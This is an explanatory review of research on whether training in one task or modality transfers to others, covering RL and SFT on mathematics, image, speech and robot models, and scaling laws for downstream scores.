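The two Qwen experiments are perhaps a more revealing comparison, because they used almost the same model and problems. In Huan and colleagues' run, RL raised Qwen's HaluEval score by 5.0 points and its IFEval score by 0.8. In Cheng and colleagues' run, those scores fell by 6.7 and 6.6 points. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps instead of 140 and used different settings for some of the tests. Even so, the disagreement weakens the claim that RL on mathematics preserves a model's other abilities. Scores on two tests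 of whether models refuse harmful requests also fell, with WildGuardTest dropping from 74.0% to 66.3%.

Qwen lost points on ToolUse after RL training partly because it kept writing after making a correct tool call. One task asked for five facts about axolotls, using a particular tool. The original model made the correct call and stopped. The RL model made the same call, then invented the next part of the conversation and called the tool again, so the scoring software marked it wrong.

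SFT again did more damage than RL. After SFT, Gemma did worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen did worse on ten. Both SFT models scored 0.0% on HaluEval, where the answer is only "Yes" or "No". A model that could no longer spot false statements would still be right about half the time if it answered yes or no, so a score of zero suggests that both had stopped giving a plain yes or no. But SFT raised Qwen's GPQA-Diamond score to 56.1%, while RL raised it to 47.3%.

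### Which strategies survive the training

Cheng and colleagues propose a mathematical explanation for these mixed results. In their account, a language model solves a problem by picking a strategy from a fixed list and then carrying it out. Each problem has a set of valid strategies that can lead to a correct answer, and RL makes the model more likely to pick strategies that are valid for the training problems.

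The theorem describes how this affects a new problem, the target. Each training problem has some overlap with the target, which measures how strongly a change on one carries over to the other. For each strategy, one adds up the target's overlap with all the training problems where that strategy is valid. If training runs to completion, only the strategies with the highest total survive on the target. They keep their original proportions, because the theorem assumes a tiny penalty for moving away from the original model. The result is:

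chance of a valid strategy after RL = original chance of a strategy that is both surviving and valid ÷ original chance of a surviving strategy

Suppose there are three strategies: setting up equations, checking cases one by one, and answering directly from memory. The original model uses them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training on maths keeps the first two, which had a combined probability of 0.8. Their new probabilities are 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375, and the third strategy disappears. The effect on a target depends on which strategies are valid for it:

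| Strategies that are valid for the target | Chance of using one before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Equations only | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Cases or memory | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Memory only | 0.2 | 0 |

The same training therefore helps with one target, hurts another and ruins a third, even though the model has learned no new strategies and carries out its existing ones as well as before. Two models can also respond differently to the same training because they start with different probabilities and overlaps.

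Cheng and colleagues prove a similar result for SFT, in which only demonstrated strategies count. If every worked solution in the example sets up equations, that strategy rises to 1 and the other two fall to 0. The first target then rises from 0.5 to 1, a bigger gain than with RL, but the second falls to 0. This would explain why SFT causes more forgetting overall but still sometimes beats RL. It could also explain why SFT harmed Gemma more than Qwen, since the worked solutions came from a Qwen model whose usual strategies were probably closer to those of the smaller Qwen.

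To see whether real models behave this way, the researchers took 240 questions in maths, science and programming, sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen before and after reinforcement learning (RL), and had another language model sort the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (the 95% interval for the drop is 0.38 to 0.78). On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the RL model used one strategy in all 16 answers.

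About 13% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the original model's 16 answers. This doesn't prove that RL created new strategies, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

The theorem makes strong simplifying assumptions, including that no two training problems overlap and that training doesn't change how the model represents problems. A bigger limitation is that nobody has measured the overlaps or listed the valid strategies for a benchmark such as ToolUse. Without that information, the theorem can fit either a gain or a loss on any benchmark after the fact, but it can't predict which will occur.

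If RL mainly shifts probability among existing strategies, the original model should catch up when it gets many attempts at each question. On GPQA-Diamond, Qwen answered 36.7% of questions correctly on the first attempt before RL and 46.0% after. With 16 attempts, the original model got at least one right answer on 91.1% of questions and the RL model on 84.5%, though varied guessing helps the original model because the benchmark is multiple choice. On BoxNet, a reasoning task where the original model rarely succeeds, the RL model stayed ahead even with 1,024 attempts, by 51% to 34%. This is also consistent with RL mainly shifting probability among existing strategies, since it can make a very rare strategy common enough to appear.

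## Models that combine text, images and speech

The frozen GPT-2 that Lu and colleagues applied to photographs had learned only from text. Many newer models learn from text together with images or speech, and developers often hope that training in one modality will improve a model's performance in another. This is hard to check because a model with an extra modality usually also differs from its text-only counterpart in data, size or speed.

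### Language learning with pictures

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while developers train language models on trillions. Children may need so few words partly because they can see what people are talking about. If so, a language model also trained on pictures should learn more from the same amount of text.

The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on at most 100 million words. Its second round, which Hu, Mueller and colleagues describe in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), added a track for models that learn from images and text. The organisers offered a dataset with 2.9 million images, in which half the words came from captions and half from ordinary text such as children's stories and film subtitles. Models in this track also had to take the text-only tests, so the organisers could see whether images made language learning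 more efficient, but no entry in the track beat the organisers' baselines.

This is weak evidence about images, because the baselines in that track were also image-and-text models. Images might have helped the entries and the baselines equally. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without images.

Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, ran that test. Earlier researchers had taken BERT, trained it further on captions, and found that its language scores usually fell. But captions are short and formulaic, so BERT may simply have forgotten how to handle more complex sentences. Amariucai and Warstadt therefore trained models from scratch on illustrated Wikipedia articles and had them keep practising on plain text throughout. They used FLAVA, a design whose developers had reported that images improved its language ability,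 and varied the number of words and images separately:

| Words | Images | Grammar score (BLiMP) | Language understanding score (GLUE and SuperGLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | None | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| 10 million | 40,000 | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| 10 million | 400,000 | 63.3 | 65.2 |
| 10 million | 4 million | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| 100 million | None | 71.3 | 70.4 |
| 100 million | 40,000 | 70.5 | 69.2 |
| 100 million | 400,000 | 71.9 | 68.9 |
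| 100 million | 4 million | 70.9 | 69.1 |

Without images, training on ten times as many words raised the grammar score by 7.4 points and the understanding score by 4.9, so both tests could detect better language learning. Adding images never changed either score by more than about 1.5 points, and it lowered the grammar score as often as it raised it. On a third test, which checks whether a model generalises from grammar or from surface features of a sentence, the models with images did better in five of six conditions and worse in the sixth.

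Amariucai and Warstadt had the resources for only one training run per condition, so they can't tell how much of their results is noise. The models with images may also have received less training on text. With 100 million words, the text-only model reached its best point after 23,818 training steps, while the others reached theirs after 12,267 to 16,542 steps, some of which went to image tasks. The experiment could have missed a small benefit from images, but not one as large as the benefit of ten times more text.

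Later rounds of BabyLM gave similar results. The organisers merged the image track into the text tracks for the 2026 round. One reason they gave in the call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), was that no entry in the image track had outperformed their baselines.

### Answering questions about images and drawing them

A unified model both answers questions about images and generates them. Its developers hope that each skill will improve the other. For example, a model that can answer questions about how a bicycle works should draw the chain in the right place, and learning to draw bicycles should make it better at spotting a missing pedal.

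Shi, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RealUnify*, tested whether unified models can use one skill to help with the other. In 600 of the tasks, the model has to work something out before it can draw the right picture, for example by doing a calculation or following program code. In the other 400, drawing should help the model answer a question, for example about a photograph cut into pieces and shuffled. The models did each task directly, and most of them also did it in two explicit steps.

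BAGEL, an open unified model, scored 32.7% on the drawing tasks when it drew directly and 47.7% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Another AI model judged the pictures, but human judges saw a similar rise, from 31.5% to 44.2%. So BAGEL often had the knowledge it needed and failed to use it while drawing. On the question tasks, BAGEL's score fell from 39.3% to 35.8% when it drew before answering, and the scores of the other seven models that could do this also fell, in some cases only slightly. Stronger models had the same problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 54.8% of these questions correctly by itself, but 31.8% when OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 first drew an intermediate picture for it.

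RealUnify shows that the models combine their skills badly within a task. It does not include a version of BAGEL trained on only one of the skills, so training on drawing could still have improved the models' answers in general.

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, March 2026) compared unified models with the base models they were built from, which can answer questions about images but can't draw. The test had 3,000 questions of 30 types, chosen because drawing might help with them. When the unified models answered directly, 13 of 17 scored lower than their base models. The losses ranged from 0.2 to 7.8 points and the four gains from 1.5 to 4.0.

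Some of these figures are uncertain. With 3,000 questions per model, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.4 points if the two models' errors were independent, and four of the 13 losses are smaller than that. Two of the models that lost, JavisGPT and TokenFlow-XL, have identical scores in every category, which may be a copying error. MammothModa2 had the largest loss. Its geometry score dropped from 39% to exactly 0%, which accounts for a third of its total loss, while its score on charts rose. It may have stopped giving geometry answers in a form the scoring software could read.

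The paired models also differ in more than whether they can generate images. BAGEL, which gained 2.5 points, grew out of a text-only model, so Wen and colleagues compared it with LLaVA-OneVision, a vision model from other developers. Even when a unified model is compared with its own base model, it has had a great deal of further training of all kinds. Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to interference between understanding images and generating them. They argue that ordinary forgetting can't be the cause, because developers keep training unified models on questions about images. That training makes forgetting less likely but doesn't rule it out. To separate forgetting from interference, someone would have to give the base model the same further training without the image generation.

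Drawing a picture before answering lowered the total score of six of the seven models that could answer with or without drawing. But it helped with some puzzles that require keeping track of a changing scene. BAGEL solved 2.1% of mazes directly and 28.1% when it drew each step, and its success rate on sliding puzzles rose from 0.9% to 19.5%. Ovis-U1's success rate on the same sliding puzzles fell from 33.4% to 0.7% when it drew, so the method works only when the model draws accurately enough.

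### Fifty-six invented objects

When developers train a model on drawing and on questions at the same time, the two kinds of data overlap. If its answers improve, nobody can tell whether the drawing practice helped or whether the model just saw more pictures of the same things. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where a New Concept Must Enter*, got around this in August 2026 in the same way as the researchers who invented composers and celebrities. They took 56 three-dimensional objects, gave each a made-up name such as "brindolt", and taught BAGEL each name through only one task. Some copies of the model learned to draw the object from its name, and others learned to name it from its picture. Then they tested each copy on the task it had not practised:

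| Training | Picks the right name out of four | Draws the right object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 3.9% |
| Drawing only | 52.0% | 65.3% |
| Naming only | 98.9% | 36.0% |

A separate image-recognition network scored the drawings by matching each one to 24 possible objects, so guessing would give about 4%. The researchers define a transfer rate as follows:

transfer rate = (score after training on the other task − score without training) ÷ (score after training on the task itself − score without training)

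The reported rate is 0.36 from drawing to naming and 0.54 from naming to drawing, though the rounded figures in the table give 0.37 and 0.52. The interval for the difference runs from −0.05 to 0.40, so the experiment doesn't show that either direction works better.

This is clear evidence of transfer, but the model gained only a limited ability from drawing. A model can pick the right name out of four just by telling which one fits best, so the researchers also removed the list and compared the probabilities that the model gave to each of eight names separately. The copy that had learned to name objects chose correctly 93.8% of the time, while the copy that had learned to draw them scored 14.1%, the same as the untrained model and close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. The multiple-choice test alone would not have revealed this null result.

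Qiu and colleagues also tested where in the network information about a new object has to be added for both tasks to benefit. They froze all the weights and, whenever the made-up name appeared in the text, shifted the model's internal representation of it towards its representation of the object's pictures. When they did this at layer 7 of 28, BAGEL drew the right object 58.4% of the time. At layer 14 the figure was 4.0%, no better than without the shift. The drawing process apparently needs enough remaining layers to use the information.

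The same method worked in Janus-Pro, a much smaller unified model, but not in Lumina-DiMOO or Omni-Diffusion. As a positive control, the researchers shifted the made-up names towards real words such as "elephant", and both models then drew what those words named. This showed that the editing worked, so the problem was probably in how the two models represent pictures. BAGEL and Janus-Pro use an image encoder that captures what a picture shows. The other two turn a picture into codes for rebuilding it piece by piece, and these codes contain little information about what the object is. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only four models, which differ in many other ways.

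A model needs some link between a new word and a picture before it can draw what the word means. In *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (October 2026), Colasurdo, Slobozhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro on Welsh Wikipedia text without any images. The model became much better at predicting Welsh, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, fell from 40.7 to 9.6. They then had it draw from Welsh prompts and measured how well each picture matched the English version of the prompt. The training closed only 3% of the gap in match scores between Welsh and English prompts.

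The model's answers to Welsh questions about images also stayed at chance, but the test had only 28 yes-or-no questions, too few to detect anything but a very large gain. Colasurdo and colleagues also warn that the model had not fully learned Welsh, since the Welsh it wrote was repetitive, so there may have been little Welsh to transfer. Still, this model never saw a Welsh word next to a picture, whereas Qiu and colleagues always taught a name together with pictures. That difference may explain most of the contrast between the two results.

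### Tasks that share knowledge

*Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (Wu, Diao and colleagues, September 2026) reports more encouraging results. The researchers took a small language model with no previous training on images and trained versions of it to answer questions about images, to generate images, or to do both. Because the versions share a design and a starting point, they provide the comparison that UniG2U-Bench lacks.

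The effect of joint training depended on which data shared layers. When all the data went through the same layers, joint training slightly improved the model's answers but made its generated images worse. When images and text had separate layers, the reverse happened. Scores on reading text in images fell from 66.8 to 62.1, while the main score for generated images rose from 57.6 to 63.5. A third design, which gave separate layers only to the images being generated, did well at both answering and generating images. Wu and colleagues did not train single-task versions of that design, so their results show that it avoids the trade-off but not how much the two skills help each other.

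They then used the third design on three subjects where drawing and answering require the same knowledge. The first was vector graphics, in which a short program describes an image as a set of lines and shapes. Both tasks used the same 359,000 pairs of programs and images, so the joint version saw no images that the single-task versions had not. Joint training raised scores from 80.6 to 81.7 for writing the program from the image, and from 80.2 to 86.5 for producing the image from the program. In the second subject, three-dimensional space, the joint version did better on eight of nine sets of questions and on every measure of image generation, but here it had also seen extra images.

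Geometry was the third subject, and there they added a useful control. A model that practises drawing geometric diagrams also sees more diagrams, which could help by itself. So they rewrote the drawing exercises as text exercises, in which the model had to describe the same diagrams in words:

| Extra training | Geometry3K | PGPS9K | MathVerse | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 72.4 | 60.1 | 71.8 |
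| Describing diagrams | 63.6 | 73.9 | 59.1 | 73.6 |
| Drawing diagrams | 65.4 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.3 |

The first two tests cover geometry and the other two cover general mathematics. Drawing helped on all four, and helped more than describing on three. On Geometry3K, though, describing the diagrams produced two thirds of the gain, and the scores have no error bars, so drawing itself accounts for a few points at most.

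These gains are compatible with the losses in UniG2U-Bench, where Wen and colleagues tested finished models on a broad set of questions, most of which had little to do with what the models had been trained to draw. Wu and colleagues matched the drawing training to the questions. A developer should not expect general image generation to improve a model's answers, but adding geometry drawing to a geometry tutor might.

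### Competition mathematics out loud

A voice assistant requires less transfer than a unified image model, because the question is the same whether typed or spoken, and many voice models contain a language model that can already answer it in writing. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) turned 2,931 written test questions into speech to measure how much of this ability remains. Their benchmark, VERA, covers competition mathematics, graduate-level science, web research, factual questions and finding details in long documents. They reworded the questions to make sense when spoken, with numbers and symbols as words, and gave text models the originals.

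The best text model averaged 54.0% across the five subjects and the best voice product, OpenAI's GPT-realtime, 11.3%. In mathematics, the scores were 74.8% and 6.1%. The two text scores belong to different settings of GPT-5, which can put more or less effort into reasoning:

| System | Form | Mathematics | Average | Seconds to first response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | Text | 74.8% | 51.7% | 4.5 |
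| GPT-5, high effort | Text | 63.5% | 54.0% | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | Text | 10.4% | 16.5% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 with a separate speaker | Voice | 59.1% | 27.0% | 10.5 |
| GPT-realtime | Voice | 6.1% | 11.3% | 2.7 |

Lin and colleagues suspect that the need to reply quickly is the cause. A text model can abandon a failed approach and start again before it answers, whereas a voice model has to start talking almost at once and can't take back what it has said.

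More time to think did not help Audio Flamingo 3, an open voice model. Its thinking mode raised its response time from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, and its average score went from 1.7% to 1.5%. This is a poor test of whether speed is the whole problem, because the model solved none of the mathematics problems in either mode and may be too weak to benefit from extra time.

The second test used LiveAnswer, a system that separates reasoning from speaking. Speech recognition turned the question into text, GPT-5 worked out the answer, and a faster model, Llama 3.3, turned the reasoning into a spoken reply. LiveAnswer scored 59.1% in mathematics, closing more than three quarters of the gap between GPT-realtime and GPT-5 at low effort. Lin and colleagues emphasise the remaining 15.7 points and attribute most of them to the speaking model, which sometimes introduced contradictions. However, LiveAnswer trailed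 GPT-5 at high effort by only 4.4 points. It did worst on the long documents, scoring 0.2% against at least 80.8% for GPT-5, because those questions require an exact string of text and the speaking model paraphrased it. Without the long-document questions, its average would be 33.7%, compared with 44.4% for GPT-5 at low effort.

VERA's main weakness is that the voice and text products it compares are different models, built for different speeds. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they can't isolate the effect of modality. They chose text models built for accuracy, so the gap they measured includes the difference between reasoning at length and replying at once. GPT-4o, an older text model that responds quickly, beat GPT-realtime by only 5.2 points on average. Its 4.3-point lead in mathematics is within the range of chance for 115 problems. Unlike GPT-realtime, the text models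 could also search the web. Most of the 68.7-point gap in mathematics therefore probably has little to do with speech.

### One model, spoken to and written to

Giving one model the same question in writing and in speech removes that confound. Hsu, Tian and colleagues did this with four open models in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026). The models always answered in text, and all four did worse when the question was spoken. On a broad knowledge test, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni scored 73.5% on written questions and 70.2% on spoken ones. On a set of reasoning problems, it scored 72.7% and 59.9%. The gap is real but much smaller than the one in VERA.

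"Web of lies" puzzles produced most of the gap in reasoning between text and speech. In these puzzles, each person says whether another tells the truth, and the model has to follow the chain to the end. Qwen2.5-Omni solved 89.6% of them when they were written and 52.0% when they were spoken, about the score expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question. On navigation problems, it scored 58.0% in both forms.

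The researchers also compared the models' internal representations of spoken questions and their written versions. In Qwen2.5-Omni and one other model, these representations became similar in the middle layers, but in the last layers both models separated right answers from wrong ones differently for speech and text. They had apparently encoded what the speaker said but did not use it in the same way as the written question. In a third model, the representations were never very similar, so the same loss of accuracy can have different causes.

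Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, showed in January 2026 that training can shrink this gap. They used RL on about 10,000 questions, each in spoken and written form. Besides the reward for a correct answer, the model earned more on spoken questions if its internal representations and its final wording resembled those of a correct answer to the written version. Average accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions changed as follows:

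| Model | Spoken, before | Spoken, after | Written, before | Written, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.3% | 76.8% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Phi-4-MM | 63.2% | 79.8% | 78.4% | 83.8% |

After training, the gap between written and spoken scores fell from 4.9 to 1.7 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 15.2 to 4.0 in Phi-4-MM, a Microsoft model. Wang and colleagues report that Phi-4-MM recovered just over 100% of its text ability. They compared the trained model's spoken score with the written score of the original text-only model, which did not have this training. The trained model's spoken score was about 95% of its own written score.

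Adding speech can also damage a model's text abilities. Qwen3-Omni, which can listen and talk, scored 73.7% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while its text-only counterpart scored 85.0%. In July 2026, Kong, Lee and colleagues largely avoided this with Audex, an Nvidia model described in *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence*. They mixed the audio data with twice as much text, including the original text model's training data. Audex scored 91.2% on the same competition, compared with 92.4% for the original model.

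Audex still scored lower than the original model on 13 of 17 text benchmarks, usually by a point or two. Its score on a test of following instructions fell further, from 82.9% to 77.8%, and it became worse at finding details in documents of a million tokens. The audio training did little harm to the model's text abilities, but there was no sign that it improved them.

VERA's voice scores are from 2025, and voice models have improved since. In a test of reasoning problems with spoken questions and spoken answers, Audex scored 90.0% and another open model, Step-Audio R1.1, scored 97.6%. Those problems are easier than competition mathematics, but the scores show that a model can reason well and reply in speech.

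### Visual questions that people find easy

Models that take in images can also fail at tasks much simpler than mazes and geometry. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short image questions that people find easy, in seven categories that range from reading text to visual tracking. Its developers filtered out ambiguous questions and checked the answers, so that a mistake would more likely reflect poor perception than a misunderstood task. The models they tested had consistent weaknesses.

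Such weaknesses limit how useful abilities learned from text are for questions about pictures. If a model miscounts a chair's legs, even good reasoning about the chair starts from the wrong number.

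## Experiments that vary the amount and variety of training

When a test finds no transfer, the model may have needed more training or more varied training. Pretraining results give this explanation some support. As developers add parameters, data and computing power, a language model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. Developers fit the curve to small models and use it to plan large ones. But abilities such as answering questions or writing programs do not always improve as smoothly as the loss.

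### From pretraining loss to task scores

Researchers have looked for a second law that links the loss to the score on a particular task. A common form is:

task score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

Researchers train a series of small models, measure each one's loss on held-out text and its score on the task, and find the values of a, b and c that fit best. If c is −1, and the models score 40% at a loss of 3.0 and 45% at a loss of 2.5, the law predicts 53.2% at a loss of 2.0, because each further drop of 0.5 raises the score by 1.65 times as much as the one before. Researchers call this a linear law because the score forms a straight line when plotted against e^(c × loss), which makes it easy to extend to larger models.

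Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often such a law holds, using results on 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. The other 28 showed five patterns:

- The score fell as the loss improved.
- The score changed direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- The score improved overall, but with a lot of scatter.
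- The score showed no trend.
- The score followed an S-shaped curve, with little change at first and then a steep rise.

The 61% of tasks that did not fit the law are not all failures of transfer. In the scattered and S-shaped cases, training did produce the ability, but results from the small models were poor predictors of how much. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another researcher might sort some tasks differently.

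The choice of held-out text can change the result even when the models and their task scores stay the same. Lourie and colleagues compared models pretrained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models pretrained on RedPajama, which also contains program code. When they measured loss on C4, both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short description. When they measured loss on code, the C4 models seemed much better, because they reached higher HellaSwag scores at a worse loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, the RedPajama models looked better with loss measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better with loss measured on code. A likely reason is that C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly even when it predicts English well.

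How a task is set up also affects the trend. Of the ten tasks that also appeared in a second group's experiments, three showed a different trend there. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in the first group's results but closely followed a scaling law in the second's, which used more answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's results, but only because those models covered too narrow a range of losses. On another task, SIQA, the first group's test software had the wrong answers marked as correct, and Lourie and colleagues left the task out of their analysis.

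Researchers at Apple disputed the claim that task scores are unpredictable. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy, Q, directly from the amount of computation used in training, C:

−log Q = A ÷ C^α

A and α are positive numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scored zero. They fitted the formula to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The predictions were off by an average of 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K's maths problems.

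This formula can describe only a score that rises steadily towards 100%. When fitting it, the researchers also excluded models that scored less than five points above guessing. Their result is therefore compatible with the 39%. A modest extrapolation works on well-known benchmarks where small models already make progress, but it can't show whether more training will help with a task on which small models still score no better than guessing.

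In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. It ranked competing models correctly 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the formula. A version given only the model's past scores did better on eight of the ten main tasks than one also given the average loss, so the average loss seems to add little once the earlier scores are known. Because the method needs the first fifth of a large training run, it can't help decide whether to start one.

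### What small models can predict

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, traced some of the problems with small-model experiments to poor tuning. They fitted the scaling law for pretraining loss to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. The smallest models were the most sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When the researchers tried only four settings for each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 they saw an imprecise one, and with 256 the law accurately predicted the larger models' loss. A trend may therefore be missing at small scale only because too few settings were tried.

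Even a well-fitted law becomes unreliable far from the data. The formula includes a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the losses of small models are too far above it to show where it is. The researchers had this problem when they compared two transformer designs. One puts the normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values in a stable range, before the main computations, and the other puts them after. The "after" design would overtake the "before" design at sizes larger than any tested if each had its own floor, but the "before" design would stay ahead if both had the same floor. Both assumptions predicted the losses of the largest models in the comparison about equally well, so the researchers could not tell from the data which was right.

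A bigger limitation for studying transfer is that the method applies only to changes in the model. According to Lourie and colleagues, models pretrained on the same data have similar abilities whenever they have the same loss, so a design that lowers the loss should also improve the abilities. This link may not be exact. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. The link no longer holds when the training data changes, and a transfer experiment changes the data by definition. Researchers therefore can't tell from a small model's loss whether a new source of data will help a large model with a given task.

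### Better protein models, same predictions

In protein language models, the loss kept improving but many of the target scores did not. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. The models learn by filling in hidden letters in millions of natural proteins. Biologists then use a model's internal representation of a protein to predict properties that are expensive to measure in a laboratory.

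In *Feature Reuse and Scaling* (2024), Li, Amini and colleagues ran 370 experiments to test whether better pretraining improves these predictions. They froze models from two families, with 38 million to 650 million parameters, and trained a simple linear model on their representations for each of ten tasks. The baselines were the raw sequence of letters, the same networks with random weights, and the same networks with their pretrained weights shuffled. They checked whether scores rose with larger models, with representations from deeper layers, and with longer pretraining.

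| Tasks | Did pretraining help? | Did more of it help more? |
|---|---|---|
| Local structure of the protein (three test sets) | Yes | Yes |
| Melting temperature, location in the cell, and three tests on mutated proteins | Yes | Not with deeper layers or longer pretraining, though three of the five improved with model size |
| Two harder tests on mutated proteins | No | No |

The improvement with model size is weaker evidence than it looks. On two of those three tasks, networks with random weights also improved as they got larger, and by a similar proportion. A bigger network gives the linear model more features, whether or not the network has learned anything about proteins.

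Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to the pretraining task, in which the model fills in hidden letters. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, since a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Learning these patterns helps the model fill in the letters, and the same patterns reveal the protein's structure. They reveal less about the temperature at which a protein melts or how strongly an artificial mutant binds to its target. On the tasks in the middle row of the table, most of the gain came from the first three to five layers, even in models with more than 30. The later layers seem to help mainly with the fill-in task.

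Networks of the same design had usually done better in an earlier study that trained them fully on the task, so the scores had not hit a ceiling. But that earlier result also limits the conclusion, since full fine-tuning might use the deeper layers in ways a linear model can't. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their threshold for counting a trend was arbitrary. They couldn't estimate how much the results would vary between pretraining runs, because that would have meant pretraining many models again. They also didn't vary the amount of pretraining data. A year later, *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025) reported that there was still no known comprehensive study of how the amount of data affects predictions of protein fitness.

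### From answering questions to moving a robot arm

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers can turn one into a robot controller, called a vision-language-action model, by adding an output stage for movements and training it on recordings of robots at work. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, tested in January 2026 what the controller gains from the original model. They converted nine vision-language models in the same way, adding less than 1% of new parameters, and tested them in three simulated environments. For three of the models they also trained a copy from random weights:

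| Model | Calvin, pretrained | Calvin, from scratch | SimplerEnv, pretrained | SimplerEnv, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5VL-3B | 3.86 | 1.38 | 48.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 4.06 | 1.77 | 46.8% | 18.2% |
| PaliGemma-1 | 3.51 | 1.13 | 55.3% | 14.5% |

The Calvin score is the average number of tasks the robot completes out of five in a row. The SimplerEnv score is its success rate at picking up or stacking objects. This is strong evidence of transfer from pictures and text to robot control, because only the starting weights differ.

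A better vision-language model didn't reliably make a better controller. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's general ability, measured by its published scores on image and language tests, with its success as a controller. The correlation was 0.84 in the Calvin environment, −0.36 in SimplerEnv and −0.19 in Libero. Kosmos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv.

The two negative correlations are very uncertain. With nine models, the 95% interval for the SimplerEnv correlation runs from about −0.8 to +0.4. Six of the nine come from one family, Alibaba's Qwen, and the other three were evaluated on different tests, so the researchers had to adjust their scores to make them comparable. Each SimplerEnv score is based on 96 trials, which gives a standard error of about five points, while the nine models' scores span only 16 points. The data show that general ability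 is not a dependable guide to robot control, though it may still matter.

The researchers tested whether training on skills closer to the robot's job would help. They tried seven versions of Qwen2.5VL with extra training on such skills, including pointing to locations, judging distances and answering questions about robot recordings. The training improved scores on the skills themselves, by about 20% for pointing and 60% for the questions about robots, for example. But none of the seven versions did better on Calvin than the model it came from. The losses ranged from 0.01 to 0.18 tasks. With 1,000 test sequences per model, chance alone could produce a difference of about 0.15, and only two of the losses were larger than that, so there is only weak evidence that the extra training did harm.

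Zhang and colleagues locate the problem in the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into features. When they froze it during robot training, Qwen2.5VL-3B's Calvin score fell from 3.86 to 2.86 and PaliGemma-1's from 3.51 to 0.50. Freezing the word representations made little difference. They suggest that answering a question about a cup and closing a gripper around it require different visual details.

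To test this, they trained Qwen3VL-4B to predict robot movements from real photographs before converting it into a controller with a frozen encoder. Success on SimplerEnv rose from 27.6% to 45.7% when this preliminary training could change the encoder, but only to 28.0% when it was limited to the language part. So the original encoder did lack something needed for robot control. But the photographs came from the same dataset as the later robot training, so the gain is closer to extra practice on the target task than to transfer. When the encoder stayed trainable in both stages, the preliminary training added only 3.1 percentage points, well within the range of chance.

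### Learning chores from human video

Robot recordings are expensive because somebody usually has to operate the robot. Video of people doing chores is much easier to collect. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (December 2025), Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested whether robots can learn from it. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists while they did four chores, for 14 hours in total. Software tracked their hands, and the researchers used the hand movements as training data in the same way as a robot's arm movements.

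In each chore, something important appeared only in the human video. The robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, for instance, but only the people sorted them by colour. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the company's model, π0.5, on robot recordings alone and another on an equal mix of robot recordings and human video:

| Chore | What only the human video showed | Robot data only | With human video |
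|---|---|---|---|
| Putting spices on a rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

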